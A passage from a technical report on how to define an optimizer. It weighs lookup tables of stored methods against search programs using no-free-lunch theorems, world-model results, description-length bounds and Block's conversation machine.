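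These successes come easily because good outcomes are common. Thomas English showed in *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function* (2000) that almost all functions on a large finite set are close to random, with good values as common and as evenly spread as bad ones. Trying outcomes at random works very well on such functions. About 459 tries give a 99 per cent chance of a result in the top 1 per cent, whether there are a million outcomes or a trillion. The hardest functions, in which one outcome is good and all the others are bad, are among the simplest to describe. Any program has to try half of the outcomes on average to find the good one.

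Chantiel's condition that the system score "unusually" highly excludes easy successes. If half of all outcomes are good, reaching one takes only one bit of optimization. Suppose instead that we count only objectives for which exactly 1,024 outcomes, about one in a thousand, are good. There are roughly 2^11,710 of these objectives, still far too many for an index. But about 14,000 outcomes chosen at random would include a good one for all but about one in a million of them. A selector that tests outcomes could therefore cover nearly all of these objectives with about 14,000 methods. The difference in how many objectives the two systems cover comes almost entirely from their selectors.

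The best-known results about performance across all objectives are the "no free lunch" theorems. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered search algorithms that evaluate one outcome at a time, never count the same outcome twice, and use the scores so far to choose the next outcome. Let d be any list of m scores. For any two such algorithms a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

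where each sum runs over every objective function f on a finite set of outcomes with a finite set of scores. Averaged over all objectives, both algorithms are equally likely to see any given list of scores, so they perform equally well by any measure that depends only on the scores.

You can check this by hand with three outcomes and two marks, which give eight objectives. Whichever outcome an algorithm tries first, four of the eight objectives mark it good. Of the other four, two mark the second outcome good, whichever one that is. So every algorithm finds a good outcome within two tries on exactly six objectives. The general proof repeats this step. Whatever scores an algorithm has found so far, the objectives consistent with them divide equally among the possible scores of any outcome it hasn't tried.

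An algorithm that does better than random tries on some objectives must therefore do worse on the rest. If "a very wide variety" meant beating random tries on average over all objectives, no search algorithm of this kind would qualify as an optimizer. So failing on most objectives doesn't distinguish a table from a search program.

But nobody has to count all objectives equally. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that the theorems use a uniform distribution only as a mathematical tool. In practice, an algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the distribution of problems it meets. Decades of work on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, have presumably produced algorithms that fit the versions researchers care about. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch"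 Theorems* (2019) reviews the related objection that the set of all functions includes many unnatural ones that would never come up. It also notes that the original theorem covers only algorithms that get information about the objective solely by evaluating it. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a selector that reads a written description of its objective.

Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, when every objective in a set is equally likely, all algorithms tie if and only if shuffling any objective's scores among the outcomes always gives an objective in the set. Such sets are rare. With three outcomes, each marked good or bad, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of objectives qualify, and with five outcomes, 63 of about 4.3 billion do. Most sets of objectives therefore favour some algorithms over others. But as Wolpert warns, nobody can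 choose an algorithm just from knowing that the real distribution isn't uniform.

So "a very wide variety" has to refer to some weighted range, such as the objectives that people or environments are likely to set. A builder can fit a table to that range by storing methods for the most likely requests. As long as only those requests come up, the theorems give no reason to prefer a search program to the table.

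Wolpert and Macready also analyze choosing procedures, which use the scores two algorithms have achieved so far on an objective to select which one continues. A sensible procedure keeps the algorithm that is ahead, and a perverse procedure keeps the other. For any fixed objective, the two procedures do equally well on average over all the pairs of algorithms that could have produced those scores. A selector that runs its methods in competition and keeps the leader therefore relies on the assumption that methods doing well now will go on doing well.

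### A finite table with an endless supply of goals

For any fixed, finite environment, some finite lookup table comes as close as anyone likes to the best possible performance, so we can't infer anything about a system's structure from its good performance there. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, a post from Dovetail's research fellowship, starts from this fact and looks at how performance grows as the setting grows.

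It considers a sequence of finite environments, each containing the one before and each with a finite set of goals. A policy is a rule that takes in a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Its performance is the sum of its success probabilities over all pairs of a goal and a starting state. A lookup-table policy lists actions for a finite number of inputs and takes one default action, such as "left", for all others. A default policy takes the same action every time.

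The main step of the proof is short. Every input includes the goal and the starting state, so a finite table can mention only a finite number of these pairs, say K. The policy's chance of success on each is at most 1, so together they add at most K to its performance. On any other pair, the policy never meets a listed input, however long it runs, because the goal and the starting state remain part of the input throughout. It therefore takes its default action every time. This gives

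performance of the table ≤ K + performance of its default action,

however large the environment becomes.

For example, suppose the goals are numbered and each takes one step. Going left achieves the even-numbered goals, and going right achieves the odd-numbered ones. With a million goals, always going left succeeds 500,000 times. A table that lists the correct action for the first 1,000 goals and otherwise goes left succeeds 500,500 times. A rule that checks whether the goal's number is even succeeds every time. With a billion goals, the table still succeeds only 500 more times than always going left, while the rule succeeds 500 million more times.

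The post concludes that a policy can't be a lookup table if its performance grows faster than that of every default policy. The inequality also shows that a policy can't be a lookup table if its lead over every default policy grows without limit, and the example needs this slightly stronger conclusion.

The rest of the proof concerns structure. The post assumes that the policy is carried out by a finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time, updates its state after each symbol, and returns the action attached to the state where it stops. A lookup table can be written as a branching tree in which every unlisted input ends in a single default state. The machine never leaves that state, and the loop from the state to itself is the only cycle.

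A policy that isn't a lookup table must assign each of at least two actions to infinitely many inputs. For each action, some of those inputs contain more symbols than the automaton has states, so the automaton must revisit a state while reading them, which makes a cycle. The post concludes that the automaton has at least two distinct cycles, one for each action. This is true only if a cycle shared by two actions counts once for each. For example, an automaton with two states that switches between "left" and "right" at every symbol has a single loop through both states.

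The post acknowledges that a machine with two cycles is still far from being an agent. The machine that separates even from odd numbers has two cycles, and nobody would call it an optimizer. Unlike a finite table, though, it has a pattern that covers unlimited inputs.

The inequality also holds in one important case where the entries are whole methods instead of single actions. Suppose the environment is fixed, the number of goals grows, and the selector recognises a finite list of K goals and runs a default method for all the others. If there are s starting states, the table does at most K × s better than the default method alone. The methods can be programs of any kind, because the argument doesn't depend on automata.

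This limit fails if the environment also grows. A single stored method for reaching the exit might work from every new starting state, so one entry could add an unlimited amount to the table's performance. The limit also matters little if the default method is capable. A table whose default is a general search program can score well on any number of unlisted goals, but only because of the search program.

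The result about cycles doesn't apply to tables of methods, because a stored method may contain loops of its own. Such a table can have any number of cycles even if nothing in it generalises. The selector is a better place to look for generalisation. If it assigns an unlimited number of new goals to the right methods, as the even/odd rule does with two methods, it must use some pattern in the goals.

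### What a broad table must contain

The inequality applies to an unlimited number of goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead kept the environment fixed. In *General agents contain world models*, they proved that a system that succeeds on many multi-step goals must contain a world model, meaning an approximation of the probabilities that actions lead from one state to another.

In their setting, the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see its current state, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The probabilities of what each action does in each state don't change over time. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times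 the best possible chance.

Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. By their Theorem 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ such that, for n greater than 1,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, the limit is the square root of 0.5/45, or about 0.105. At a depth of 5,001, it falls to about 0.0105. Rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.001, the limit at depth 51 is about 0.0067, nearly seven times P, so an agent may do well without a useful estimate of P.

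The proof recovers the probability from a series of choices the agent makes. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.7, after which the door closes again. The agent must pull the lever 50 times and can aim for the door to open either at most r times or more than r times. Its first action reveals which it has chosen. An optimal agent chooses "more" when r is below 35 and "at most" when r is 35 or more, because 35 is the median number of openings. An observer who tries every r from 0 to 49 sees the agent choose "more" 35 times out of 50, which gives an estimate of 0.7.

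The theorem applies to any system that meets its conditions, including a table of methods, regardless of how the system makes its choices. In the example, a table with 50 rows could store the 50 choices along with instructions for reaching and pulling the lever. The probability is then present as a pattern across the rows, though no single row contains it.

A full table that met the definition would be enormous. Cifuentes (2026) notes in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially. For an environment with two states and two actions, that is roughly 2^4,096 goals at depth 3. But the proof by Richens and colleagues uses only n composite goals for each probability it recovers, so a much smaller table can still reveal part of the model. Cifuentes also shows that goals offering a choice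 between just two sequences are enough. Richens and colleagues ran an experiment with 20 states and five actions in which the agent failed completely on some goals, but a version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

The result is different for myopic agents, which pursue only goals they must achieve immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect success on these goals allows no useful estimate of the probabilities. If one button opens a door more often than another, an agent needs to know only which is better. Pressing that button is optimal whether the two work 90 and 80 per cent of the time or 20 and 10 per cent. A table of one-step methods can therefore be perfect without containing a world model.

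These theorems make it harder for a table to be both broad and ad hoc. If its methods succeed on enough multi-step goals in the same environment, a designer can use them together to recover the transition probabilities and then plan for goals that aren't in the table. The methods may also overlap directly, since a method for opening safe 417 and then safe 418 contains most of what is needed to open either one. A table of unrelated methods, like the one for the million safes, has to leave out such combined goals.

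Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning, so we can't conclude that the table plans. Cifuentes's extension shows how little an agent may do with the model. It covers agents that choose at random and environments that they can't fully observe, provided the failure rate is below one half. (At one half, an agent could make every choice between two options by tossing a coin, which would reveal nothing.) For P = 0.5, a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, the extension raises the error limit from about 0.105 to about 0.19.

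The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that under the best policy for the goals in the proof, the agent makes one sensible choice at the start and then moves at random. Because there is no time limit, random movement eventually brings the agent to the right state often enough. A table could store the first choice for each goal, and a random-number generator could pick the later moves. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might make the result false, and that an agent whose goals concerned only what it could observe might not need to know the underlying world.

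All these results assume that the agent receives its goal explicitly, and an observer recovers the model by changing the goal and watching the response. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that also has to work out which environment it is in. For example, two buildings might have identical lobbies, with the exit on the left in one and on the right in the other. The paper proves that if an agent does nearly as well as possible in both buildings, its memory on reaching the lobby must differ between them. A table that used only the goal and the current room to select a method would therefore fail in one building. But a table with separate entries for different histories could succeed in both, because the theorem doesn't specify how the memory works.

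A system that searches has to use its model. If the model gives each pull of the lever a 0.7 chance of opening the door, a planner can calculate that four pulls give a better than 99 per cent chance of opening it at least once. The 50-row table contains the same information, but it has no entry for how many pulls to allow and no part that could calculate the number.

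## Excluding the table by its size or its separable parts

A table of a million methods covers very few of all possible objectives, but someone could build it, and it passes Chantiel's test. A definition could exclude it because of how it divides into parts or how much space it takes up.

### The giant group of parts

Chantiel's amendment in *A new definition of optimizer* excludes any system that is just "a giant group of parts", where each part is good for one objective but useless for specifying high scorers on others. The table of a million safes looks like this kind of system.

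Taken literally, however, the amendment fails to exclude even this table, because the selector is also one of its parts. The selector opens no safe by itself and is useful for every objective on the list, so the amendment has to exempt it. The exemption must be narrow, because some selectors are optimizers, such as one that searches for the best outcome and then runs the method for it. A reasonable rule would exempt a plain index and count any selector that does more than look up an entry as a part.

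The amendment also needs a rule for dividing a system into parts. If a part can be as small as a logic gate, the table no longer looks ad hoc, because a single gate doesn't score highly on anything and is useful for building almost any program. We learn nothing from dividing the system if a part can be as large as the whole.

Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) offers a criterion, though its aim is to prove that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world very probably contains a search process and a model of the world. To count as a distinct subsystem, the search process must interact with everything else only through a narrow interface, with a problem going in and a plan coming out. Such an interface is called a Markov blanket. Anyone who knows what passed through it learns nothing more about the inside by studying the outside. A cosmic ray that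 flips a bit doesn't break the blanket, because it is only noise.

By this criterion, the table divides neatly into a selector, which takes an objective and returns a number, and a set of methods, each of which takes a start signal and returns a series of actions.

### Scrambling the parts

A designer can remove these divisions without changing what a system does. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Flint considers an agent that first models the world and then plans, doing both by gradual adjustment. A second agent could arrive at the same plan while mixing the two processes. It would repeatedly draw several candidate models, check how well each fits the evidence, and adjust its plan slightly for each one, giving more weight to the better models. The second agent generally needs more computation than the first, and it never stores a best model that an inspector could find.

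The table of safes is even easier to scramble. Suppose the designer keeps the first combination but replaces each later one with a string that marks where it differs from the one before. To open safe 417, the system starts with combination 1 and applies the next 416 strings in turn. The strings take as many bits as the combinations did, and the extra instructions might add a few hundred bits. But now only the first string opens a safe by itself, so the system is no longer a group of parts that each score highly on something.

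The amendment could allow an inspector to rearrange the system before dividing it, since a short rule turns the scrambled table back into the plain one. But "run the system on each of a million objectives and store what it does" is also a short rule, and it turns any optimizer into a table. To avoid excluding every optimizer, the amendment should allow only rearrangements that another short and practical rule can reverse. The designer can easily scramble the plain table again, but recovering an optimizer from a list of its results is usually much harder.

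Flint thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version of an agent has to keep modelling and planning separate. Separation does make the table more efficient, since the scrambled version must process a million strings to open the last safe, while the plain version reads only one.

### How much the methods can share

Suppose every method contains the same 1,000 bits of code for moving the same robot arm. Each method is then slightly useful for specifying the others. If any usefulness counted, a designer could protect a table from the amendment by copying a small routine into every method. So the amendment needs a threshold, such as Chantiel's vague requirement that a description become "significantly" shorter. Sharing 1,000 bits shortens a million-bit description by only 0.1 per cent.

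Comparing the methods two at a time can miss much of what they share. Method 418 might share 1,000 bits with each of 900 other methods, and a different 1,000 bits each time. Any one of the 900 supplies only 1,000 bits of method 418, but together they supply 900,000, so a designer who has them all needs only 100,000 new bits to specify it. The amendment should therefore compare each method with all the others together.

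Even extensive sharing between methods doesn't make a system an optimizer. If 900,000 of each method's million bits were a common library for controlling the arm, the methods would help one another a great deal, and the amendment would no longer exclude the table. But the library only moves the arm where a method directs it, and plays no part in choosing what to do.

Methods can also be combined. If one method fetches any key and another opens any locked cupboard, a system that runs them in order can get things out of locked cupboards. *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* (2026) proposes that large language models are huge table-like collections of shallow circuits, with the output of one serving as the input of another. A commenter objected that such circuits allow almost any behaviour, since any program could be built from circuits as small as single logic gates. Whether a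 table of combinable methods counts as an optimizer depends on how its selector chooses the sequence. If the selector looks up a stored sequence, it is still an index, but if it compares sequences to find a good one, it is a planner.

### A search program inside the table

Suppose a table holds a trillion bits of ad hoc methods and one general search program of 10 million bits, which is one part in 100,000. The amendment doesn't exclude this system, because the search program is useful for specifying high scorers on many objectives.

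That verdict is right if the selector runs the search program for every objective that isn't on the list, because the system contains an optimizer and uses it, whatever else it contains. The verdict is less clearly right if the selector never runs the program. The program then does nothing until someone changes the selector, like the code in the printed book. Hubinger and colleagues' definition would exclude the system until that change, while Chantiel's would include it from the start.

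An inspector could test how much the search program matters by deleting it and measuring the system's performance again. If performance falls only on objectives not listed in the table, the system gets its generality from the program and the rest of its performance from the table. If performance falls on every objective, the stored methods probably rely on the program, which would mean the system isn't really a table.

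### A limit on length

A limit on size avoids the need to identify parts. This approach comes from work on what LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* page describes as the question of whether systems that behave like agents must have an internal structure that makes them agentic. In April 2024 Alex Altair, an agent foundations researcher, sketched a way to make the question precise. Altair's policies receive observations from an environment and respond with actions, one bit at a time. Every policy runs in every environment of some varied class for t steps and receives an overall performance score. The filter keeps the policies in the set

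POL(t, r, n) = {π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n}.

The first condition requires policy π to score at least r. It can't exclude tables, because a table could list the actions of any policy that performs well. The second condition excludes large tables by limiting the policy's description to n bits.

A table of this kind needs a row for every possible history of observations. With one bit per step, there are 2^t histories of t steps, so every extra step doubles the number of rows. A program that calculates its actions can stay the same length however long it runs. *GAZP vs. GLUT*, a LessWrong post, describes a table of all conversations made of twenty ten-word remarks from a vocabulary of 850 words, which comes to 850^200, or about 10^586, conversations. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) likewise argues that memorised responses are practical only in relatively simple environments.

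Altair hopes to show that the surviving policies have more agent structure as the run gets longer, the required performance rises and the length limit falls. This is a plan for a theorem, and Altair leaves the measure of agent structure undefined. The length limit has to leave room for at least one capable agent, because very short programs can't do much. The environments also have to be varied. In mazes without loops, the rule "stay against the left wall" always finds the exit. This very short rule would pass the filter, but nobody would call it an agent.

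A table of methods is harder to exclude than a table of single actions, because each method is a program that can respond to any number of observations. The table of a million methods takes a trillion bits whether it runs for ten steps or ten billion. Its size depends on how many objectives it covers, so the filter excludes it only if good performance requires success on many objectives. For example, a limit of 10 million bits leaves room for at most ten unrelated methods of a million bits each. Requiring success on eleven objectives that each need a separate method of that size would exclude the table.

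### The smallest possible table

In *Ruling out lookup tables* (2025), Alfred Harwood calculates how small a lookup table can be. Harwood defines a lookup table as a program that lists a representation of each input with its output, and searches the list for the input it receives. The entries can be encoded, with a separate program to decode them.

Let m be the number of cells, counting inputs and outputs, so that the table holds m/2 pairs. Suppose that string i appears in nᵢ cells and that its codeword has lᵢ bits. The table then takes

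L = Σ nᵢ lᵢ

bits. To make L small, the designer wants short codewords, especially for strings that appear often. But a program has to be able to tell where one codeword ends and the next begins. This is possible only if the lengths satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality,

Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1.

The inequality sets a fixed total that the codewords share. A one-bit codeword uses half of it, and a ten-bit codeword uses 1/1,024. The best code uses the whole total, since otherwise the designer could shorten some codeword.

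Harwood finds the best lengths with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for minimising one quantity while holding another fixed. Shortening codeword i slightly saves bits in proportion to nᵢ and uses up budget in proportion to 2^(−lᵢ). At the minimum, the ratio of saving to cost must be the same for every codeword, or the designer could gain by shortening one and lengthening another. So 2^(−lᵢ) is proportional to nᵢ. The budget shares add up to 1 and the nᵢ add up to m, which gives 2^(−lᵢ) = nᵢ/m, or lᵢ = log₂(m/nᵢ). The smallest table therefore takes

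L_min = Σ nᵢ log₂(m/nᵢ) = m·H

bits, where H is the entropy of the cells' contents, meaning the average information in a cell chosen at random. (Real codewords need a whole number of bits, which can only make the table longer.)

For example, suppose a table answers "yes" to 500 inputs and "no" to another 500. It has 2,000 cells, half for inputs and half for answers. Each input appears once, so its cell takes log₂(2,000) bits, or about 11. Each answer appears 500 times, so each of its cells takes only log₂(2,000/500) bits, or 2. The total is about 13,000 bits, compared with about 22,000 if all 2,000 entries were different.

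An inspector can use the bound without looking inside a program. Suppose a 10,000-bit program gives correct answers to 502 inputs, and all the inputs and outputs are different. A table would have 1,004 cells and take at least 1,004 × log₂(1,004), or about 10,011, bits, so the program can't be a table. With 501 pairs the bound is about 9,989 bits, which is too low to exclude a table. For a program of a million bits, Harwood calculates that about 31,500 pairs are enough. A program that passes the test might still compute a different function from the one the inspector has in mind, if the two agree on the inputs tested.

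The result also depends on requiring the table to store its inputs. Programmers often let an entry's position stand for its input. For instance, *GAZP vs. GLUT* describes a multiplication table in which two indices locate each product. If the 502 inputs are the numbers 1 to 502, such a table needs to store only the outputs, which take 502 × log₂(502), or about 4,500, bits. A 10,000-bit program has room for that if the code that translates the entries is short. The inspector would need about twice as many pairs to exclude these tables too.

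For a million objectives with a million different methods, the bound is 2,000,000 × log₂(2,000,000), or about 42 million bits. This is a very low estimate when the methods are unrelated. The full table takes a trillion bits because the translating program has to contain every method, while a codeword only identifies one. Still, the bound shows that a 10-million-bit program that responds differently to each of the million objectives isn't a table.

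### Are tables and calculations on a spectrum?

A commenter on Harwood's post found the distinction somewhat arbitrary, because Harwood lets a table work together with a decoding program. The commenter described two programs that seem to fall in between. One divides its input by a number N and looks up the remainder in a table. The other can recognise a correct answer but can't work one out, so it goes through the possible answers until it finds a correct one.

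Harwood agreed that programs range from efficient to inefficient in length, but said that a table has a distinctive structure. For every input, an inspector can point to a row that represents just that input and its output. Compressing the entries preserves this property. The program that looks up remainders doesn't have it, because many inputs share a row. Harwood therefore doesn't count that program as a table, even though it contains one, and accepts that it may be shorter than the bound. Calculating the remainder is already part of computing the function.

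Harwood's answer about the other program, that a program has to calculate the right answer before it can check a proposed one, was less successful. The commenter pointed out that someone can test a possible solution to an equation without knowing how to solve it. This case is easier to classify if the question is whether the program is an optimizer, because trying candidates until one passes a test is a simple kind of search.

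Another commenter asked about programs that use a formula to shorten the input before looking it up in a table. Harwood conceded that an inspector has to count different outputs instead of inputs to rule out a table anywhere inside a program. For example, a program that squares the last digit of a number can use a ten-row table, and testing it on a billion numbers won't rule that table out. A selector that sorts a billion objectives into twenty groups needs only twenty methods, though it must use some pattern in the objectives, as the even/odd rule does.

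One commenter also objected that, for most practical purposes, calculating a function is just a very good way to compress its table. The commenter thought that a program's algorithm nearly always matters more than whether the program is a table, and noted that almost all real programs mix calculation with lookup. Harwood replied with the example of two AI systems that perform equally well in training, one by calculating the best strategy and the other by looking it up. Knowing which is which helps to predict what they will do in a different environment. The commenter answered that this hardly matters if people can test the systems on a very broad range of inputs. That may be true of an arithmetic program, but nobody can test a system on more than a tiny fraction of the objectives it might receive.

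### The total cost

The following test, which is original to this report, builds a charge for size into Chantiel's definition. Chantiel's test gives the designer the first system free, which favours a huge table. The total-cost test adds the table's trillion bits back. For a range of objectives f₁ to f_k, a system S passes if

K(S) + Σ L(fᵢ | S) is much smaller than Σ L(fᵢ).

The left side is the description length of the system plus the lengths of all the changes. The right side is the total length needed to specify a separate high scorer from scratch for each objective. As before, running time is limited so that brute-force search can't make every description short.

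Suppose there are a million objectives, and a method for each takes a million bits to specify from scratch. The table holds an unrelated method for each objective, and a designer can set its selector to any one of them with 220 bits. A 10-million-bit optimizer can be directed at any one objective with 1,000 bits.

| What the designer uses | System | All changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate methods from scratch | none | 1 trillion bits | 1 trillion bits |
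| Table of methods | 1 trillion bits | 220 million bits | about 1 trillion bits |
| Optimizer | 10 million bits | 1 billion bits | 1.01 billion bits |

The table is 0.02 per cent larger than the separate methods combined, while the optimizer is about 990 times smaller. For a single objective, the optimizer would be ten times as large as an ad hoc method, and it becomes smaller than the separate methods combined only from the eleventh objective on.

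The test also gives a graded answer for tables whose methods share material. If 900,000 bits of each method are a common library, the table can store the library once and add 100,000 bits per method. The total is about 100 billion bits, a tenth of what the table would need if each method were written from scratch. Whoever applies the test still has to decide whether a tenfold reduction is enough.

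The answer depends on which objectives the test includes. If it includes only the million listed objectives, a table of a million methods with the 10-million-bit optimizer inside takes no fewer bits than separate methods would. If it covers a billion objectives of the same difficulty, separate methods take 1,000 trillion bits, while the combined system takes about 2 trillion, or about 500 times fewer. Half of those 2 trillion bits are for the system itself, and half are for directing the optimizer at objectives that aren't on the list.

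### Stored size and shortest description

The total-cost test uses description length, which can be far smaller than the space a table takes up. The multiplication table for the numbers 1 to 100 has 10,000 products, which take 140,000 bits to store at 14 bits each. The Python program `print([a*b for a in range(1,101) for b in range(1,101)])` produces them all and is only 448 bits long.

The same can happen with a table of methods. Suppose the 10-million-bit optimizer wrote every method in the table, and that stating each objective takes 1,000 bits. We can then describe the table by giving the optimizer, the list of objectives, and an instruction to run the optimizer on each objective and store the results. This description takes about 1.01 billion bits, although the table itself still takes up a trillion. Adding 220 bits for each change brings the total to 1.23 billion bits, about 1/800 of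 what starting from scratch would take. The table passes the test easily, even though it only looks up stored methods and has no method for a new objective.

The amendment about parts has the same weakness if it measures usefulness by shortest descriptions. Each method might take a million bits to describe by itself. But one description of 1.01 billion bits covers all of them, so each method takes only about 1,010 bits on average, given the earlier methods on the list. By this measure the methods are very useful for specifying one another, so the amendment doesn't exclude the table. In practice, a designer with the methods but not the optimizer might be unable to exploit this.

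Adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the description, as Levin does, hardly helps. If the optimizer took 2⁶⁰ steps to write the table, which is about 37 years at a billion steps a second, this would add only 60 bits. A strict limit on running time could exclude the short description, but only if the optimizer took long enough to write the table.

Stored size does exclude the table. If the test charges the table for the trillion bits it takes up, the table saves nothing, whatever produced its contents. The designer could reduce the stored size to about a billion bits by keeping the optimizer and the list of objectives and generating each method on request. But the system would then run an optimizer whenever it received an objective, so it would be correct to count it as one. (The safes allow no such reduction, because their combinations came from coin tosses.)

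A limit on stored size can also exclude real optimizers. Adding a trillion meaningless bits to a search program's file would put it over the limit without changing what it does. An inspector could correct for this by deleting whatever the system can lose without performing worse on any objective in the test. This would remove all the meaningless bits but none of the table's methods, because deleting any one of them would make the system fail at one of its objectives.

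Stored size is also much easier to measure than the length of the shortest description, which no program can compute for every table. A compression program may find a shorter description of a table, but its failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. For example, a short program can generate a file of pseudo-random digits that ordinary compression programs shrink no further than a file of truly random digits.

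General limits like this one don't determine what people can find out about actual systems. For example, an inspector might discover a table's short description by finding the optimizer that wrote it. Wentworth makes a similar point about Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide a nontrivial question about the behavior of arbitrary programs. Wentworth doesn't accept the theorem as a disproof of the claim that agents contain search processes, because real agents and environments aren't arbitrary programs.

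## Crediting the optimization to whatever wrote the table

If an optimizer wrote every method in a table, it seems natural to say that the optimization happened during the writing and that the table only stores the results. On this view the table isn't an optimizer, but its success is evidence that one exists or existed elsewhere. The idea comes from an older philosophical debate about whether a machine could hold an intelligent conversation by looking up its replies.

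### Block's conversation machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Block wanted to refute the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. So he described a machine that has this capacity but, in his opinion, no intelligence.

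People can type only a finite number of different sequences of sentences in an hour. A very large team of programmers lists every sequence that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, and the machine stores the list. To keep the replies in character, the programmers might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds all the sequences that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the sequences that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Block also describes a more compact branching tree that stores each shared opening only once.

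Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that very conversation. Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also passes on someone else's replies. But unlike a person answering by radio, who has to hear the question first, the programmers finished their work before the judge typed anything.

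Block argues that this reasoning does not deny intelligence to every machine that people design. Designers could instead give a machine general principles of learning and problem solving, and whatever it then did with them would be its own achievement. The same distinction separates a table of methods from a search program. Whoever compiled the table of safes entered the digits that it dials, whereas the inventors of A* never thought of the route it finds across Japan.

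However, Block's verdict doesn't depend on who deserves the credit. He adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its information processing would still be of the most elementary kind. The programmers' role only explains why such a simple machine appears intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows its lack of intelligence. Behaviour does expose the table of safes, which fails on any new safe, but Block's machine has an entry for everything a judge could type within the hour.

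### Replies about size

Block considers the objection that nobody could build the machine. By his rough estimate, there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, which gives 10^1,500 sequences. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He adds that anyone who amends that claim to require a machine of reasonable size has conceded that the machine's insides matter.

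Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block is right in principle, but argues that a judge can find out about a machine's insides just by talking to it. Suppose a judge chooses k series of remarks at random from all the possible ones, and the machine replies sensibly to at least 75 per cent of them. If it could handle fewer than half of all the possible series, the probability of this result would be below e^(−k/16), which is about one in 10^27 when k is 1,000. The machine can therefore almost certainly also handle a vast number of remarks that nobody has typed.

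The second step is that a machine can't have memorised replies to so many remarks. Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of possibilities. Shieber estimates that the universe can store at most about 10^120 bits, and rounds this up to 10^200 to be safe. The base-2 logarithm of 10^200 is about 664, and English carries roughly one bit per character, so a conversation of about 670 characters has more possible versions than the universe could store. Speaking that many characters takes less than a minute. Even if the universe could hold 10^1,200 bits, a conversation of about 4,000 characters would exceed its capacity. Shieber acknowledges that this limit comes from physics, not logic.

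The same calculation gives a much lower limit for a trillion-bit table on a laptop, about 40, which is the base-2 logarithm of a trillion. If customers may request any objective they can describe in 50 characters, there are about 2^50, or 10^15, possible requests, and the table doesn't have even one bit for each. A tester making random requests would soon find one it can't handle. But the table of safes accepts only a million serial numbers and has a full method for each, so a tester who keeps to those numbers will never find a gap.

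Hector Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), uses a simpler task. A person who can't add sits in a room with a book, and visitors hand in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers to add. With Book A, the person turns to the chapter for the first number, then to the section for the second, and so on until they reach the sum. This book would need 10^200 entries. A version with only 10^20 entries would be useless, because the chance that it covers a random list is one in 10^180.

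Book B is no longer than a pamphlet. It has a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits and four short procedures for adding columns and carrying. Levesque claims that anyone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition. Someone using Book A could "in principle" produce sums without knowing how to add, but Levesque considers this possibility vacuous because Book A can't exist.

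Levesque thinks a procedure that uses a large table can still be addition. If a device stores the sums of all 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, and the person uses it to add each number on the list to a running total, Levesque counts this as addition in base ten billion. But someone who had memorised the same sums, and only ever had to add two ten-digit numbers, would not know how to add. The stored sums are the same in both cases, but only the procedure for running totals extends easily to longer lists and longer numbers. This is close to Chantiel's idea that an optimizer's way of succeeding should be useful elsewhere. The table of safes is like the memorised sums, because it doesn't help with opening another safe.

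Neither reply refutes Block, because a coherent counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is, even if nobody could build it. The replies do show that nobody will encounter Block's machine, which matters more for a definition of "optimizer" meant for actual systems. But a table of a million methods fits on a laptop, so anyone who denies that it is an optimizer needs a reason other than size.

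### Where the table came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008) is about consciousness rather than intelligence. It imagines a human body controlled by a giant lookup table, which responds to every input as a particular person would and even writes papers about consciousness. Yudkowsky asks where this table came from. Almost all tables of that size would produce gibberish, so there must be some reason this one doesn't. The obvious explanation is that someone simulated a human brain, gave it every possible input and stored the outputs. In that case the papers come from the simulated brain, and the table transmits them much as a cellphone transmits a person's speech.

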